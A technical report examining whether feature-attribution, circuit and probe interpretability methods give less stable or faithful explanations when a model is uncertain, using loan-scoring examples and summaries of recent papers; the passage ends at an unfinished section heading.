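# Do interpretability tools work worse when the model is uncertain?

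## What it means for a model to be uncertain and for an explanation to be valid

Interpretability tools are methods for working out why a machine-learning model produced a given output. Some score the parts of an input, some trace the computation inside the model, and some read information off its internal state. Researchers mostly report how well a tool does on average over many inputs, but people who oversee a model tend to want the reason for one decision, often one that could easily have gone the other way.

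Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate each loan applicant's chance of default and refuses anyone above 50%. It refuses one applicant at 51% and another at 99%. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that creditors in the United States must send rejected applicants a notice listing the "principal reasons", and that these must reflect the real basis of the model's decision. An interpretability tool will produce a list of reasons for the first applicant, such as low income and existing debt, and one in exactly the same format for the second. The question here is whether the two lists deserve the same trust.

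### Measuring how sure the model is

Model confidence is how strongly the model favours its chosen output, usually read from its output probabilities. For this applicant it is 0.51. The margin is the gap between the first and second choices, here 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over all the possible outputs:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one output has all the probability and 1 bit for a fair coin. Log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), are zero when p is 50% and have no upper or lower limit.

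| Probability of default | Margin | Entropy (bits) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 4.60 |

The first two rows differ by four percentage points, as do the last two, but in log-odds the gap between the last two is about ten times as large (1.65 against 0.16). So when a decision is confident, a feature's effect can look trivial if a tool measures it in probability and large if the tool uses log-odds.

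When a model has only two possible outputs, confidence, margin and entropy always rank cases by uncertainty in the same order. With more outputs, the rankings can differ. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to three answers has a margin of 0.05 and an entropy of 1.56 bits. A model that assigns 0.40 to one answer and 0.06 to each of ten others has the same confidence, but a margin of 0.34 and an entropy of 2.96 bits. The first model is therefore less certain than the second by margin but more certain by entropy. A finding about "uncertain inputs" is hard to use unless the reader knows which measure was used to select them.

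### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose the bank trains five versions of its model on different samples of its records. All five might give the applicant 0.51, or they might give 0.10, 0.90, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.50, which also average 0.51.

The first scenario suggests aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. People with this file default about half the time, and more records of the same kind would not change that. This uncertainty is usually called "irreducible", but it is irreducible only given the features the model receives. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, points out that measuring an additional feature can reduce it. For example, a history of rent payments might separate the defaulters from the rest.

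The second scenario suggests epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge or training data. The records do not determine the answer, so each version has filled the gap differently. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) measures epistemic uncertainty in such a group of models as the variance of their predictions, which is 0 in the first scenario and about 0.11 in the second. A popular alternative subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction. The difference, about 0.35 bits in the second scenario, counts as epistemic.

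Both numbers should be interpreted with caution. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each to mean several different quantities. They say the entropy remainder only estimates how much uncertainty infinite further data would remove, and that this estimate can be poor. They also object to treating a model's uncertainty as a measure of its accuracy.

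A model is miscalibrated when its confidence doesn't match its accuracy. For example, if the model had given a thousand past borrowers a 51% chance of defaulting and 700 of them defaulted, it would be miscalibrated at that level. The bank can detect this only across a group of decisions. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. For a tool that explains the model, a miscalibrated 51% is still a near-tie, because the tool has to account for the score the model computed, not the one it should have computed. Calibration matters more to the reviewer, who uses the score to decide which files to open.

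### Weak evidence and conflicting evidence

The log-odds of 0.04 are a sum, and very different sets of terms can add up to it. *Signed Evidence Flow* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) splits a model's score into signed terms, one for each feature. The positive terms add up to the support for the outcome, S⁺, and the sizes of the negative terms add up to the opposition, S⁻. The net evidence, S⁺ − S⁻, sets the decision, and the evidence mass is S⁺ + S⁻.

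Suppose one applicant has support of 0.12 and opposition of 0.08, and another has 2.02 and 1.98. Both have net evidence of 0.04, so both score 51%. The first applicant's evidence is weak, with a mass of 0.20, because nothing in the file pushes the model far either way. The second's is conflicting, with a mass of 4.00, because strong opposing influences nearly cancel. Opoku and Banahene prove that for a two-way classifier of this kind, confidence determines the degree of conflict only if it also determines the mass, which in general it does not. They also define a conflict score, 2·min(S⁺, S⁻)/(S⁺ + S⁻), but near a tie it is high for both applicants (0.80 and 0.99), so the mass distinguishes them better.

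*Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) draws the same contrast using counts of evidence for two classes. Counts of (50, 50) represent conflict and counts of (1, 1) represent a lack of evidence, but both produce an even split between the classes. The paper links the lack of evidence to inputs unlike the training data. Weak evidence overlaps only partly with epistemic uncertainty, though, because an average applicant who resembles many in the training data can also give the model little evidence for either class.

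Weak evidence and conflicting evidence should affect tools differently. If a tool gets every term wrong by up to 5% of its size, the errors for the applicant with weak evidence total at most 0.01, too little to change the sign of the net evidence. For the applicant with conflicting evidence, they can reach 0.20, five times the net evidence, and the tool's terms may then add up to the opposite decision. If the tool instead adds random noise of about 0.05 to each term, whatever its size, the ranking of the strong, opposed features barely changes, while the ranking of the weak ones becomes close to arbitrary. Studies that group all low-margin inputs together will make these effects harder to distinguish.

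### Uncertainty in a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The spread of these probabilities is the kind of uncertainty closest to the loan example and the easiest to measure, but it combines uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the wording. For example, a model may split probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", although they mean the same thing.

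Repeated sampling comes closer to measuring uncertainty about the answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ask the model a question several times, group the replies that imply one another, and compute the entropy over the groups. In one of their examples, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. If ten replies split six to four, the entropy over meanings is 0.97 bits. If all ten gave the same wrong answer, the entropy would be zero, and the authors treat such consistent errors as a separate problem that their measure doesn't address.

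A model that reasons at length before answering may be nearly certain of its final token because the preceding reasoning leads to only one answer, even though a second run would reach a different one. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cautions that token probabilities may be a less reliable guide to uncertainty in recent reasoning models.

A model can also state its confidence in words, either as a number or through hedges such as "probably". Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compare this stated confidence with the probability of the answer's tokens and stress that both depend on the prompt. The same answer gets a different token probability after a bare question than after a prompt that requests a guess and a probability. Stated confidence can also be high while the probabilities for the first token of the answer are widely spread, as *What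 Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes. A reviewer who sees only the words would then classify a near-tie as confident.

### What goes into each tool and what comes out

Feature attribution takes a model, one input and the output to be explained, usually along with a reference point such as the average applicant. It returns a number for each feature. Some methods compute the number from gradients, meaning the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes slightly. SHAP, which Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) set out in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, averages a feature's effect over combinations of the others:

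$$\phi_q = \sum_{A \subseteq F \setminus \{q\}} \frac{|A|!\,(Q-|A|-1)!}{Q!}\,\big[g(A \cup \{q\}) - g(A)\big]$$

Here F is the set of all Q features, and g(A) is the model's expected score when only the features in A are known. Suppose the bank uses only income and debt. The average score is −1.40 in log-odds. Knowing only this applicant's income raises it to −0.40, knowing only the debt raises it to −0.60, and knowing both raises it to 0.04. Income adds 1.00 if it comes first and 0.64 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.82. The same steps give 0.62 for debt. The two values sum to 1.44, the difference between this applicant's score and the average. The calculation doesn't use the refusal threshold, so strictly speaking these values explain why the applicant looks riskier than average, not why the application fell just over the threshold. Opoku and Banahene account for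 the threshold by adding its fixed distance from the average as one more term.

Circuit analysis starts with a model, a narrow task and pairs of contrasting prompts, and produces a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components and connections said to carry out the task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) gives the example of "The book on the table" and "The books on the table", where the output measured is the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs. Activation patching replaces one internal activation with its value from the other prompt and measures how much the output changes. Doing this for every connection is slow, so attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients. The researcher averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the connections with the largest scores. The circuit therefore describes how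 the model does the task in general, and using it to explain a single prompt on which the model is uncertain is a further step. Circuit papers also use "margin" slightly differently. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the model's raw score for the correct answer minus that of the strongest rival, so a confident mistake has a large negative margin.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations on an input and returns a label or a probability for some property of interest. A researcher trains it on activations from many inputs labeled with that property. Farquhar and colleagues use a logistic regression probe as a baseline. It predicts from the model's final hidden state whether the model's answer was correct. Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train theirs to predict the entropy over meanings,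 which avoids the repeated sampling. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model used it to reach its answer.

### Faithfulness, stability and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what determined the model's output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two. They suggest that the worst case may be a plausible but unfaithful explanation, such as one given to a judge who relies on a model's prediction of reoffending. They also describe a hypothetical tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool, even though its highlights would contain no true information about how the model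 works.

Nobody can directly observe the process that determines a model's output, so researchers measure faithfulness indirectly, for example by deleting the features an explanation highlights and checking how the output changes. Shanklin and colleagues show that different measures of this kind can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input, the random seed or the data sample changes slightly. For small changes to the input, Zhu and colleagues use a worst-case ratio over a neighbourhood N(x) of nearby inputs:

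$$L(x) = \max_{x' \in N(x)} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

A large L means that some nearby input gets a very different explanation. The explanation may still be faithful, because near a decision boundary the model's own behaviour may change sharply between neighbouring inputs, and a faithful explanation then has to change with it. Some stability measures allow for this. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) lists one that divides the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output instead of the change in its input. Stability does not guarantee faithfulness either, since a tool that printed "income" for every applicant would be perfectly stable and often wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a reporting checklist that calls for at least one measure of faithfulness and at least one of stability.

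In this report, a tool is valid on an input if its result for that input is faithful and stable enough to rely on. A probe describes a model's state rather than explaining a decision, so it is valid if it correctly reads the property it is meant to detect.

### The two claims

The first claim is that explanations become less valid as the model's uncertainty rises. Mikriukov and colleagues propose a version of this for epistemic uncertainty. Where it is high, the training data have left the decision boundary poorly defined, so explanations should be unstable and unfaithful. This reasoning does not automatically apply to low-margin predictions, since five models can agree perfectly that an applicant stands at 51%. The claim could also be true of some tools and false of others. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed grading faithfulness separately for different regions of the input space, and those regions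 could be defined by the model's confidence.

The second claim is that this decline hides what overseers most need to see. It depends on the first claim and on two other conditions. Uncertain cases must be over-represented among those that people review, and reviewers must not notice the failure, since a reviewer who knows that a tool is unreliable when the model is 51% confident can discount it or look elsewhere. Average scores make the failure easy to miss. If a tool were valid on 95% of confident decisions and 50% of uncertain ones, and one decision in twenty were uncertain, its average would be just under 93%, but it would be right only half the time for a reviewer who reviewed only uncertain decisions.

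## How stable feature attributions are near a decision boundary

A decision boundary is the set of inputs whose scores fall exactly on the threshold between two decisions, and an input has a low margin when its score is close to that threshold. A small change to a low-margin input can change the decision, but the arithmetic of SHAP shows that it doesn't necessarily change the explanation as well. Explanations were less stable for uncertain predictions in most experiments, though the low margin may not be the cause.

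### What the sum rule allows

As in the loan example, SHAP in effect reveals an input's features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each. Within any one ordering, the steps lead from the baseline v(∅), which is the model's average output over a background sample of other inputs, to its actual output f(x). The attributions φ therefore have to add up to the difference:

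$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - v(\varnothing)$$

For a near-tie, this rule fixes the total and leaves the individual terms free. Take a model whose baseline is zero in log-odds, and three inputs with three features each:

| Input | Contributions (log-odds) | Total | Probability | Smallest gap in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 0.10, −0.06, −0.04 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Conflicting evidence | 3.0, −1.8, −1.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
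| Confident, with similar features | 1.02, 1.00, 0.98 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Tools usually rank features by the size of their contributions, ignoring the sign. Suppose each contribution has an error of up to 0.05 in either direction. The features of the weak-evidence input could then come out in any order, but the ranking for the conflicting-evidence input can't change, because its two closest features differ by 0.6. If the errors are instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the top two features of the weak-evidence input swap places about 29% of the time, and the bottom two about 41% of the time. For the conflicting-evidence input, even the closest pair is more than eight standard deviations from swapping.

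So a ranking can be stable at a low margin and, as the last row of the table shows, unstable at high confidence. Its stability depends on the gaps between neighbouring contributions relative to the errors in those contributions. If errors grow in proportion to the contributions, the weak and conflicting inputs have equally stable rankings, because every number in one is exactly 30 times its counterpart in the other. Uncertain predictions have less stable rankings in general only if they tend to have smaller gaps or larger errors.

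The contributions for an input on the boundary cancel only if the baseline, the average input, is also on the boundary. If the average is far from the boundary, an input reaches the boundary only through large contributions. Contributions can then all be tiny only for inputs near the average, which the model classifies with confidence.

### Noise in the input

If the decision boundary is straight, being close to it doesn't affect a gradient-based explanation. The log-odds of a logistic regression change at the same rate everywhere, so their gradient is the same for an applicant with a predicted probability of 51% as for one at 99%. Explanations can become unstable where the boundary bends. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi et al., 2024) gives the example of two patients with similar cholesterol, similar sodium intake and the same diagnosis. Near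 a jagged boundary, the gradient can make cholesterol the top feature for one patient and sodium for the other, while a smoother boundary gives both patients the same top feature.

Hill and colleagues turn this into a measure of how much one explanation should reveal about another. For two points on the boundary, this similarity is exp(−λd), where d is the distance between them along the boundary and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, two points one unit apart in a straight line have a similarity of 0.37 if the boundary between them is straight and 0.21 if it is a semicircle. They prove that bending a boundary made of flat pieces always lowers the version of this similarity that they use for points off the boundary. Lower similarity raises their estimate of how uncertain an explanation is. The theorem makes the intuition precise but doesn't test it, because it is about their estimate rather than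 the explanations themselves.

Mikriukov and colleagues tested this in March 2026, but they sorted inputs by epistemic uncertainty instead of margin. They used four public datasets on wine quality, dry beans, rice varieties and protein location in *E. coli*. They trained five kinds of model on them, which were logistic regression, a random forest, a small neural network and two versions of gradient-boosted trees. Their most informative experiment used only the three larger datasets and the random forest, which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees. They measured uncertainty as the variance of the trees' predictions, divided the test inputs into low, medium and high groups of equal size, and drew 50 inputs from each.

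They then computed SHAP values for each input before and after adding random noise, with a standard deviation of 1%, 5% or 10% of each feature's own spread, and repeated this with ten random seeds. To compare the two rankings of features they used Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here n is the number of features, C is the number of feature pairs in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. The rice table has seven features, which make 21 pairs, so swapping two adjacent features in one of two identical rankings lowers tau to 0.90. In the bean table, which has 16 features, the same swap lowers it only to 0.98.

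In all three tables and at every noise level, explanations were most stable in the low-uncertainty group, somewhat less stable in the medium group, and far less stable in the high group than in either of the others. More noise widened the gap. This is good evidence that a random forest's explanations are more fragile where its trees disagree. It is less clear what the result means for close decisions, because disagreement and closeness are hard to separate in a random forest. If every tree gives a probability near 0 or 1, the variance of their predictions is almost exactly p(1−p), where p is the forest's overall probability. That variance is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.05 when p is 95%. Mikriukov and colleagues let their trees grow up to 15 levels deep, and deep trees tend to give such extreme probabilities. The high-uncertainty group therefore probably contained many near-ties, and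 the experiment can't show whether disagreement or closeness made the explanations less stable.

Some of the change may also have been legitimate, because the noise alters the model's predictions too. This is a bigger problem for the bean table, which has seven classes, because the SHAP values explain whichever class the model predicts. If noise tips a close decision from one variety to another, the rankings before and after may explain different varieties. With only two classes, such a flip reverses the signs of the SHAP values but doesn't change their sizes.

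In another experiment, they added columns of random noise to the data, retrained the models, and measured how much of the total attribution went to the real features. SHAP gave the noise columns a larger share of the attribution for uncertain inputs. They interpreted this, along with a test in which they removed the top-ranked features, as a sign that the explanations were unfaithful. But a forest trained on noise columns can use them in its predictions, especially where it has few examples to learn from. In that case, SHAP would be right to report them, and the weakness would be in the model.

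The paper's most striking number is much weaker evidence. On 100 photographs of tomato leaves, Mikriukov and colleagues found a correlation of −1.0 between epistemic uncertainty and the stability of two gradient-based explanations. They added noise at seven levels (including none), averaged the uncertainty and the stability over all 100 images at each level, and calculated the rank correlation between the seven pairs of averages. A rank correlation is −1.0 whenever one average always rises as the other falls. Noise makes the model less certain and changes the explanation, so average uncertainty rises and average stability falls as noise increases. The file size of the compressed photographs would probably correlate with stability just as strongly, because it also tends to rise with noise.

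The correlation therefore doesn't show whether, at a given level of noise, the images the model is less sure about have less stable explanations. Suppose that under light noise one image has an uncertainty of 1 and a stability of 0.8, and another has an uncertainty of 2 and a stability of 0.9. Under heavy noise, their uncertainties are 3 and 4 and their stabilities are 0.4 and 0.5. The averages go from 1.5 and 0.85 to 3.5 and 0.45, a perfect negative correlation, even though the more uncertain image has the more stable explanation at both noise levels. The correlations for the tables use the same kind of averaging. In a few examples of tomato leaves from the two extremes of uncertainty, explanations held up better under the heaviest noise for the leaves the model was confident about (a similarity above 0.47, against about 0.3). The comparison of three groups remains the most reliable result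 because it follows individual inputs.

### Changes in the training data

An explanation can also change when the model changes. For the 2021 paper *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues trained groups of models on different subsets of the same data and compared their explanations for the same person. They counted a person as uncertain if the models disagreed unusually strongly. On a census dataset used to predict income, the variance of exact Shapley values across models was 0.39 for uncertain people and 0.07 for the rest.

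The sum rule makes part of this increase unavoidable. Each model's attributions have to add up to its prediction minus its baseline, so if one model predicts 10% and another predicts 90%, and their baselines are similar, their attributions can't agree, even if each explanation is perfectly faithful to its own model. But the variance didn't increase with SmoothGrad, which averages gradient-based attributions over noisy copies of the input.

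Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, avoid retraining and ask how far a few extra records could move each attribution. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups called leaves, and the output of a leaf is the share of its training examples that belong to the target class. If a leaf has N examples and n of them are in the class, adding m records with unknown labels could move its output anywhere in the range

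$$\left[\frac{n}{N+m},\ \frac{n+m}{N+m}\right]$$

The width of this range is m/(N+m). With two extra records, the width is 0.29 in a leaf with 5 examples and 0.04 in a leaf with 50. If the structure of the tree stays the same, each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs. Zhu and colleagues can therefore find its minimum and maximum by placing the extra records, one at a time, in whichever leaf moves the value most. For a random forest, this procedure gives a somewhat wider interval than the exact one.

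They applied this to random forests on four tables, with two extra records. For each test input, they compared the margin with the average length of its SHAP intervals. The rank correlations were −0.74 for diabetes, −0.46 for breast cancer, −0.65 for radar signals and −0.72 for mortality, so inputs closer to the decision boundary tended to have wider intervals. Unlike the tomato-leaf result, these correlations are across individual inputs and use the margin directly.

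These results don't show that a low margin causes wide intervals. The width m/(N+m) doesn't depend on n, so an evenly split leaf has the same interval width as a unanimous one of the same size. Leaf size is a more likely cause. Splitting a group whose members all had the same outcome doesn't improve a tree, but the tree may keep dividing a mixed group until the pieces reach the minimum size, which was 5, 10 or 20 examples in these experiments. Near-ties would then tend to fall in small leaves, which have wider intervals. If that is right, the correlation comes from the way trees grow and might be weaker in a model that learns differently.

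A feature can also have a stable rank even when the interval for its attribution is wide. Zhu and colleagues describe two patients from the diabetes data, this time using a single tree. For the patient the tree predicts to be diabetic, the size of the attribution for blood glucose could be anywhere from 0.334 to 0.365. No other feature can exceed 0.114, so glucose is certain to rank first. For the patient it predicts to be healthy, the range for glucose is only a quarter as wide, from 0.133 to 0.141, but it overlaps with the range for body mass index, from 0.122 to 0.135, so the method can't guarantee which of the two ranks first. Zhu and colleagues point out that the proper test is to bound the difference between two attributions under the same leaf outputs, and they leave a full study of this to future work.

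They checked their intervals against real retraining by training 100 more forests on resampled data. The length of an interval correlated at 0.80 to 0.92 with how much the attribution actually varied. But they calculated these correlations across the features of one input and then averaged over inputs. The check therefore confirms that the method can pick out the least stable features within an explanation, but it doesn't establish whether the method can also pick out the least stable explanations, which the link with the margin requires.

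### Repeated runs on the same input

Many tools rely on random sampling, so an explanation can vary even when the model and the input stay the same. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input. In *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) ran LIME repeatedly on inputs from a tabular diabetes dataset and a synthetic dataset, and on the decision boundary point nearest to each input. In about 94% of cases, the explanations varied more at the boundary point than at the input.

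Distance to the boundary only partly explained instability. Madaan and colleagues found that a leading cause was having several boundary points at about the same distance from the input. The boundary has a different slope at each of them, so each run of LIME picks up a different mixture of slopes. They predicted that an explanation would be stable if the second-nearest boundary point was at least 5% further away than the nearest. Depending on the dataset and the explainer, between 84% and 97% of the inputs that passed this test were stable, although they used a looser standard for "stable" on the synthetic data. An input halfway between two stretches of boundary could fail the test even if the model was fairly confident about it.

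SHAP has its own source of randomness in the background sample that supplies values for missing features. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew five different samples of 100 rows and compared the resulting explanations. They used five kinds of model and four tabular datasets, two on credit, one on income and one on diabetes. The model and its prediction stay the same between runs, so none of the variation can reflect a change in the model's behaviour. This makes it a cleaner test of SHAP than adding noise to the input.

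Measuring only the overall distance between two sets of SHAP values can miss changes in which features rank highest. Hwang and colleagues checked both. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious missed payments, the distances for a transformer-based model were all small by their reference standard. Yet the set of top three features differed between two runs in 49% of comparisons, and the single most important feature differed in 43%. On the other credit dataset, German Credit, the top feature changed in only 4% of comparisons.

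Explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions (probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6) than for certain ones (at most 0.1 or at least 0.9). On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, several models' rankings varied more when the prediction was certain.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that this could happen when attributions are small and close together, so that modest errors reorder them. For example, the model gave one applicant in the German Credit data a 94% probability of bad credit, but the four highest median attributions were only 0.055, 0.050, 0.042 and 0.038. Across five runs, no feature made the top three more than three times, and the feature "number of existing credits" ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This applicant is the confident input from the table of three examples, and the evidence is spread over many features of similar strength.

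The sum rule may explain why Give Me Some Credit in particular is the exception. Only 6.7% of its borrowers had serious missed payments, so the model's average output should be near 0.07. The attributions for a confident prediction of 0.02 then add up to only about −0.05, while those for an undecided prediction of 0.50 add up to about 0.43. In the income table, where 44% of people are in the higher-income class, the total is about 0.06 for an undecided prediction and 0.51 for a confident prediction of 0.95. If so, distance from the average would predict stability better than distance from the boundary, and the two would coincide only when the classes are roughly balanced. This is still a conjecture, because large contributions can cancel to give a small total, and Hwang and colleagues neither measured the gaps within individual explanations nor established class imbalance as the cause.

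Sampling noise is the easiest of these problems to reduce, since quadrupling the sample size halves the random error in an average. When Hwang and colleagues increased the background sample from 100 rows to 1,600 for the transformer-based model on Give Me Some Credit, disagreement about the top three features fell from 49% to 19%. On the diabetes table, using all the training data reduced disagreement to roughly zero. Larger samples can take a long time to process, since one run with 100 rows on Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

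Summarising the background data as a set of typical cases gives repeatable answers with less computation. This greatly reduced the variation between runs. But on Give Me Some Credit, 78% to 90% of the resulting explanations had different top three features from an explanation that used the full background data. A reviewer who reran the tool to check its answer would therefore see consistent results, even though the list changes when the full data are used.

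### From small tables to language models

Most of this evidence comes from models with between 7 and 79 input features and a few possible outputs. A language model may read thousands of tokens and choose among tens of thousands. With more features, the differences in importance between neighbours in the ranking are probably smaller. When Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP on a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, two runs gave different top three features in 78% to 84% of comparisons, though they caution that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having more features. A full ranking of tokens may therefore usually be unstable, however confident the model is, and a reviewer would do better to check whether a small group of important tokens stays the same.

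*Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (2024) is closer to the case of interest. Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma trained five language models, including BERT and GPT-2, to classify sentiment or detect hate speech. They then corrupted the test sentences with typos, synonyms, masked words and other noise, and applied four gradient-based attribution methods. For each sentence the model classified correctly, they compared the model's uncertainty with how well the words highlighted by each method matched those that human annotators had marked as important.

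If uncertainty made explanations worse, the correlation should have been negative. It was negative on one sentiment dataset when the researchers included the corrupted sentences, ranging from about −0.07 to −0.38 for epistemic uncertainty. On the other two datasets it was positive with and without the corrupted text, reaching 0.57 for hate speech. The researchers suggest that models trained on messy social media text may be better at finding the important words when they are unsure.

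High uncertainty therefore didn't imply implausible explanations, but agreement with human annotations measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Marjanović and colleagues also didn't correlate uncertainty with the stability of the explanations. Their result is a reason not to assume that the pattern from small tables carries over, but it doesn't show that the pattern fails. Their models also had fewer than a billion parameters, far fewer than current language models have.

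Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, cover both image and language tasks, using a different idea of stability. They keep only the features that an explanation selects, hide the rest, and check how often the prediction survives when they reveal up to r more features at random. In one example, a few patches of a photograph are enough for the model to recognise a sea turtle, but revealing three more changes its answer to "coral reef". The authors show that, under certain conditions, the share of cases in which the prediction survives is at least

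$$1 - \frac{Q}{\gamma}$$

where γ is the distance to the decision boundary and Q reflects how strongly the model's output depends on the features. If Q is 0.1, the guarantee is 80% when γ is 0.5 and nothing at all when γ is 0.1. This ties stability directly to closeness to the boundary, but only as a guarantee. An explanation with no guarantee may still be stable in practice.

The weak-evidence and conflicting-evidence inputs are equally stable in this sense if their contributions simply add up, because multiplying every contribution by 30 never changes the sign of a partial total. Yet random errors of 0.05 scramble the feature ranking for the weak-evidence input but not for the conflicting-evidence input. Researchers who report that a language model's explanations are "unstable when it is uncertain" would need to specify whether the ranking changed or a partial total changed sign.

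Sparse data and bent decision boundaries can make attributions unstable in any model, but the small leaves that may explain the results of Zhu and colleagues occur only in trees. Disagreement among the 100 trees of a random forest can be measured without extra training, whereas training even five versions of a large language model would be extremely expensive. Sampling noise depends on the tool. SHAP would need a great many model runs to cover a long prompt, while a plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass and gives the same result every time, up to rounding.

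## Why gradient methods can fail on confident decisions instead

A plain gradient gives the same result on every run, even when that result is wrong. It measures how the output would respond to a very small change in the input, but an explanation usually has to account for a large change, such as the difference between this applicant and an average one. The effects of small and large changes can differ greatly where the output has levelled off, as a probability does when the model is confident.

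### Saturation

An output is saturated when it is so close to its limit that small changes barely move it. For a two-way choice with log-odds z, the gradient of the probability is

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

The derivative of a predicted probability p with respect to its log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If one more missed payment adds 0.1 to an applicant's log-odds of default, it raises a 51% chance of default by about 2.5 percentage points and a 99% chance by about 0.1.

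The small gradient doesn't by itself make the explanation of a single decision wrong. In a logistic regression, p(1−p) multiplies every feature's gradient equally, so the features rank in the same order at 99% as at 51%. But when researchers average scores over many inputs, an input at 50% counts about 25 times as much as one at 99% with the same effects in log-odds, so the average mostly describes the uncertain inputs. This applies to the circuit experiment on singular and plural verbs, because it measures a difference in probabilities.

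Saturation inside the model can change the order of the features if it affects some more than others. Suppose the bank's model adds up to 3 to the log-odds of refusal as debt rises, but adds nothing more once debt reaches a year's income. For an applicant who owes two years' income, the gradient for debt is zero, so a gradient method ranks debt last even if it contributed the most. Such applicants will often get confident refusals, but a high income could bring one of them back to 51%, so internal saturation is an unreliable sign of a confident output.

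### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients is an attribution method designed to deal with saturation. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As with SHAP, the attributions from integrated gradients add up to the full change in the output, F(x) − F(x′). Suppose the baseline has log-odds of 0 and the input has log-odds of 4.60, so the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.99. Extrapolating from the gradient at the input accounts for a rise of only 0.046. Integrated gradients accounts for all 0.49, because the path from the baseline to the input includes the steep part of the curve. In the debt example, with no debt as the baseline and log-odds as the output, it assigns debt its full contribution of 3.

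*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) describes a controlled test on small recurrent networks with adjustable saturation. Integrated gradients performed much better than multiplying each input by its gradient.

But individual attributions can be wrong even when their total is right. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) followed the path from a blank image to each of 2,500 photographs. They computed attributions for the logit, a model's raw score for a class before conversion to a probability. In one image classifier, Inception-v3, the logit completed 90% of its rise in the first 28% of the path on average. The rest of the path added little to the total because the gradients for individual pixels, though still sizeable, mostly cancelled out in the sum. Yet the attributions from that part were about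 2.5 times as large overall as those from the steep part.

The attributions from the flat part were also worse. Miglani and colleagues scored each ranking of pixels by comparing the effect of deleting the top-ranked pixels with that of deleting the bottom-ranked ones. The steep part scored 0.28, the whole path 0.25 and the flat part 0.16. Attributions from the steep part were also the least sensitive to noise. The researchers didn't sort the photographs by confidence, so the experiment shows that saturation harms integrated gradients, but not that the method works worse on confident predictions.

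### Choosing the quantity to explain

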